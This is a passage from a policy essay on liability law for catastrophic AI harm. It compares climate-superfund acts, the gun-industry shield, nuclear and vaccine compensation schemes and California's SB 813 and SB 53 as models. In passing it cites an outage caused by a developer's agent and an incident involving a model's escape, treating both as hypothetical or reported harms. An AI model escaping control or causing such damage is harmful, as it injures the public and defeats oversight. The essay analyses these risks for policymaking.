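The other main objection is that the acts reach too far beyond the state. New York's act would charge a company for oil it pumped in Texas and sold in Japan. This argument has been the more damaging one, and two federal judges accepted versions of it when they struck down New York's act in August and September 2026. Vermont faces similar suits from business groups and the federal government. The New York rulings do not bind Vermont's federal court, but the same appeals court covers both states, and it rejected New York City's climate suit in 2021. The Supreme Court's decision in *Suncor* could settle much of the dispute.

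A legislature could not copy this formula for AI, even if the courts uphold it. The formula works because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, and AI has no agreed unit of contribution to catastrophic risk. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and SB 53 already uses it to decide who is covered. But two developers can train equally large models and create different risks, if one tests its model on isolated machines and the other on machines with a route to the internet. If a legislature divided the $30 billion in losses from the outage in proportion to computing power, a careful developer with 40% of the total would owe $12 billion for an outage caused by another developer's agent. Dividing the losses by revenue or number of users would be no better.

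No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a state would also have no damage to charge developers for, while Vermont can add up the cost of roads that have already washed away. After a sudden AI catastrophe, investigators would probably know whose model was responsible, and the state could charge that developer for all of the damage.

Legislators could still use an industry charge if they collected it in advance. The United States has long financed a fund for oil spills partly with a tax of a few cents on each barrel. The tax doesn't depend on how carefully each company handles its oil, but a rough measure is much easier to defend for a small regular contribution than for a bill of $12 billion. Computing power or revenue might be a good enough basis for contributions to a similar AI fund. Either would do little to make a developer more careful, however, since the developer would pay the same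 whether or not it took the $20 million precaution.

### Shielding an industry

Legislators sometimes conclude that existing law is too generous to claimants. Starting in 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers and dealers over the cost of shootings, often for public nuisance. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun companies for harm that criminals do with their products. The Act also required courts to dismiss such suits that were already under way.

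The act's most important exception covers a company that knowingly violates a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and so causes the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut used this exception to sue over advertising for the rifle used in the shooting. The state's highest court allowed the suit in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico relied on the same exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), alleging that gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not alleged enough to show that they did, so the act barred its suit. The Court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

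Supporters of the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act argued that lawsuits should not destroy a lawful industry or let judges make policy that legislatures had rejected. AI companies can make both arguments. But the act gave victims nothing in return for the claims they lost. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators accepted a compulsory insurance scheme in exchange for a cap on their liability. When Congress gave vaccine makers broad protection in 1986, it also created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Tran considers the vaccine and nuclear schemes as possible models for AI but asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

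The usual proposal for AI would give developers legal protection in exchange for outside scrutiny. California's SB 813 originally took this approach. Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified developers' "heightened care", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. If a certified model then harmed someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury thought this would reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation.

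The presumption that the developer was careful would mostly have repeated existing law, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would have had the most effect where another rule helped the claimant, such as one that lets jurors infer carelessness from a malfunction. Jurors might also have given a state-approved certificate more weight than it deserved.

Legislators removed the presumption before the bill passed, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The act that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers no immunity. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that can assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the identified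 standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. A developer could therefore show the jury a favourable audit, and a claimant could point to recommendations in an audit that the developer had ignored.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office presents the act as a flexible framework that lets California lead while the federal government cannot or will not act. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. BSA, which represents software companies, had called SB 813 premature because California does not generally require private companies to have their AI audited. That is a fair criticism of the order in which the state is acting, but Illinois will require audits from 2028, and agreed standards for auditors would be useful there.

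A stronger liability shield might not have made anyone safer. Suppose certification gave a developer complete immunity but the auditor required the $20 million precaution. Without the precaution, the developer in the power-outage example would expect to pay at most $10 million a year in damages, so it would rather give up the shield. A richer developer that could pay the full $30 billion would expect to pay $30 million a year, so it would want the certificate, but it would already have had good reason to take the precaution. If the auditor missed the problem, the victims would collect nothing from either developer. Offering immunity in exchange for certification makes more sense if customers insist on certified models, or if the auditor finds dangers the developer did not know about.

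### Acting before the harm

Dickinson, who prefers general rules that courts apply case by case, thinks legislators should usually wait. He argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have produced wonder, then fear, then hasty statutes. Lawmakers must guess how a technology will develop, and if they guess wrong, they can lock in an early design or protect the established companies that helped write the rules. He would allow changes to the law that are "rare, modest, and general".

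The record so far partly supports him. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, his case study, requires intentional access, which is a sensible test for human hackers but fits AI agents badly. The reporting statutes did not cover something close to the Hugging Face incident less than a year after the first of them took effect. His worry about protecting incumbents is less convincing here, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heaviest duties.

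The larger problem with waiting for cases is that the early ones may be too large to learn from. Disasters do produce legislation. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 15 years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But Exxon was rich, and the oil trade continued. A statute passed after an AI catastrophe would come too late to give the developer a reason to be careful, and it could not make an insolvent developer pay or recover logs that nobody had kept. If it held the developer liable for conduct that was lawful at the time, it would also face the retroactivity objection.

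Legislatures could start with what they cannot fix after a catastrophe. Requirements to carry insurance, preserve test records and report escapes have to be in place beforehand. Legislatures can more safely leave courts to decide whether a model is a product, or how much monitoring a careful developer needs, because a court can answer those questions after the event and still compensate the victims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act without waiting for a reactor accident, and amended it repeatedly as the industry grew.

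California's SB 53 provides for a small part of this revision. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department does not have to consider whether the penalties are high enough to deter violations, or whether developers should have to report a model's escape when it injures nobody.
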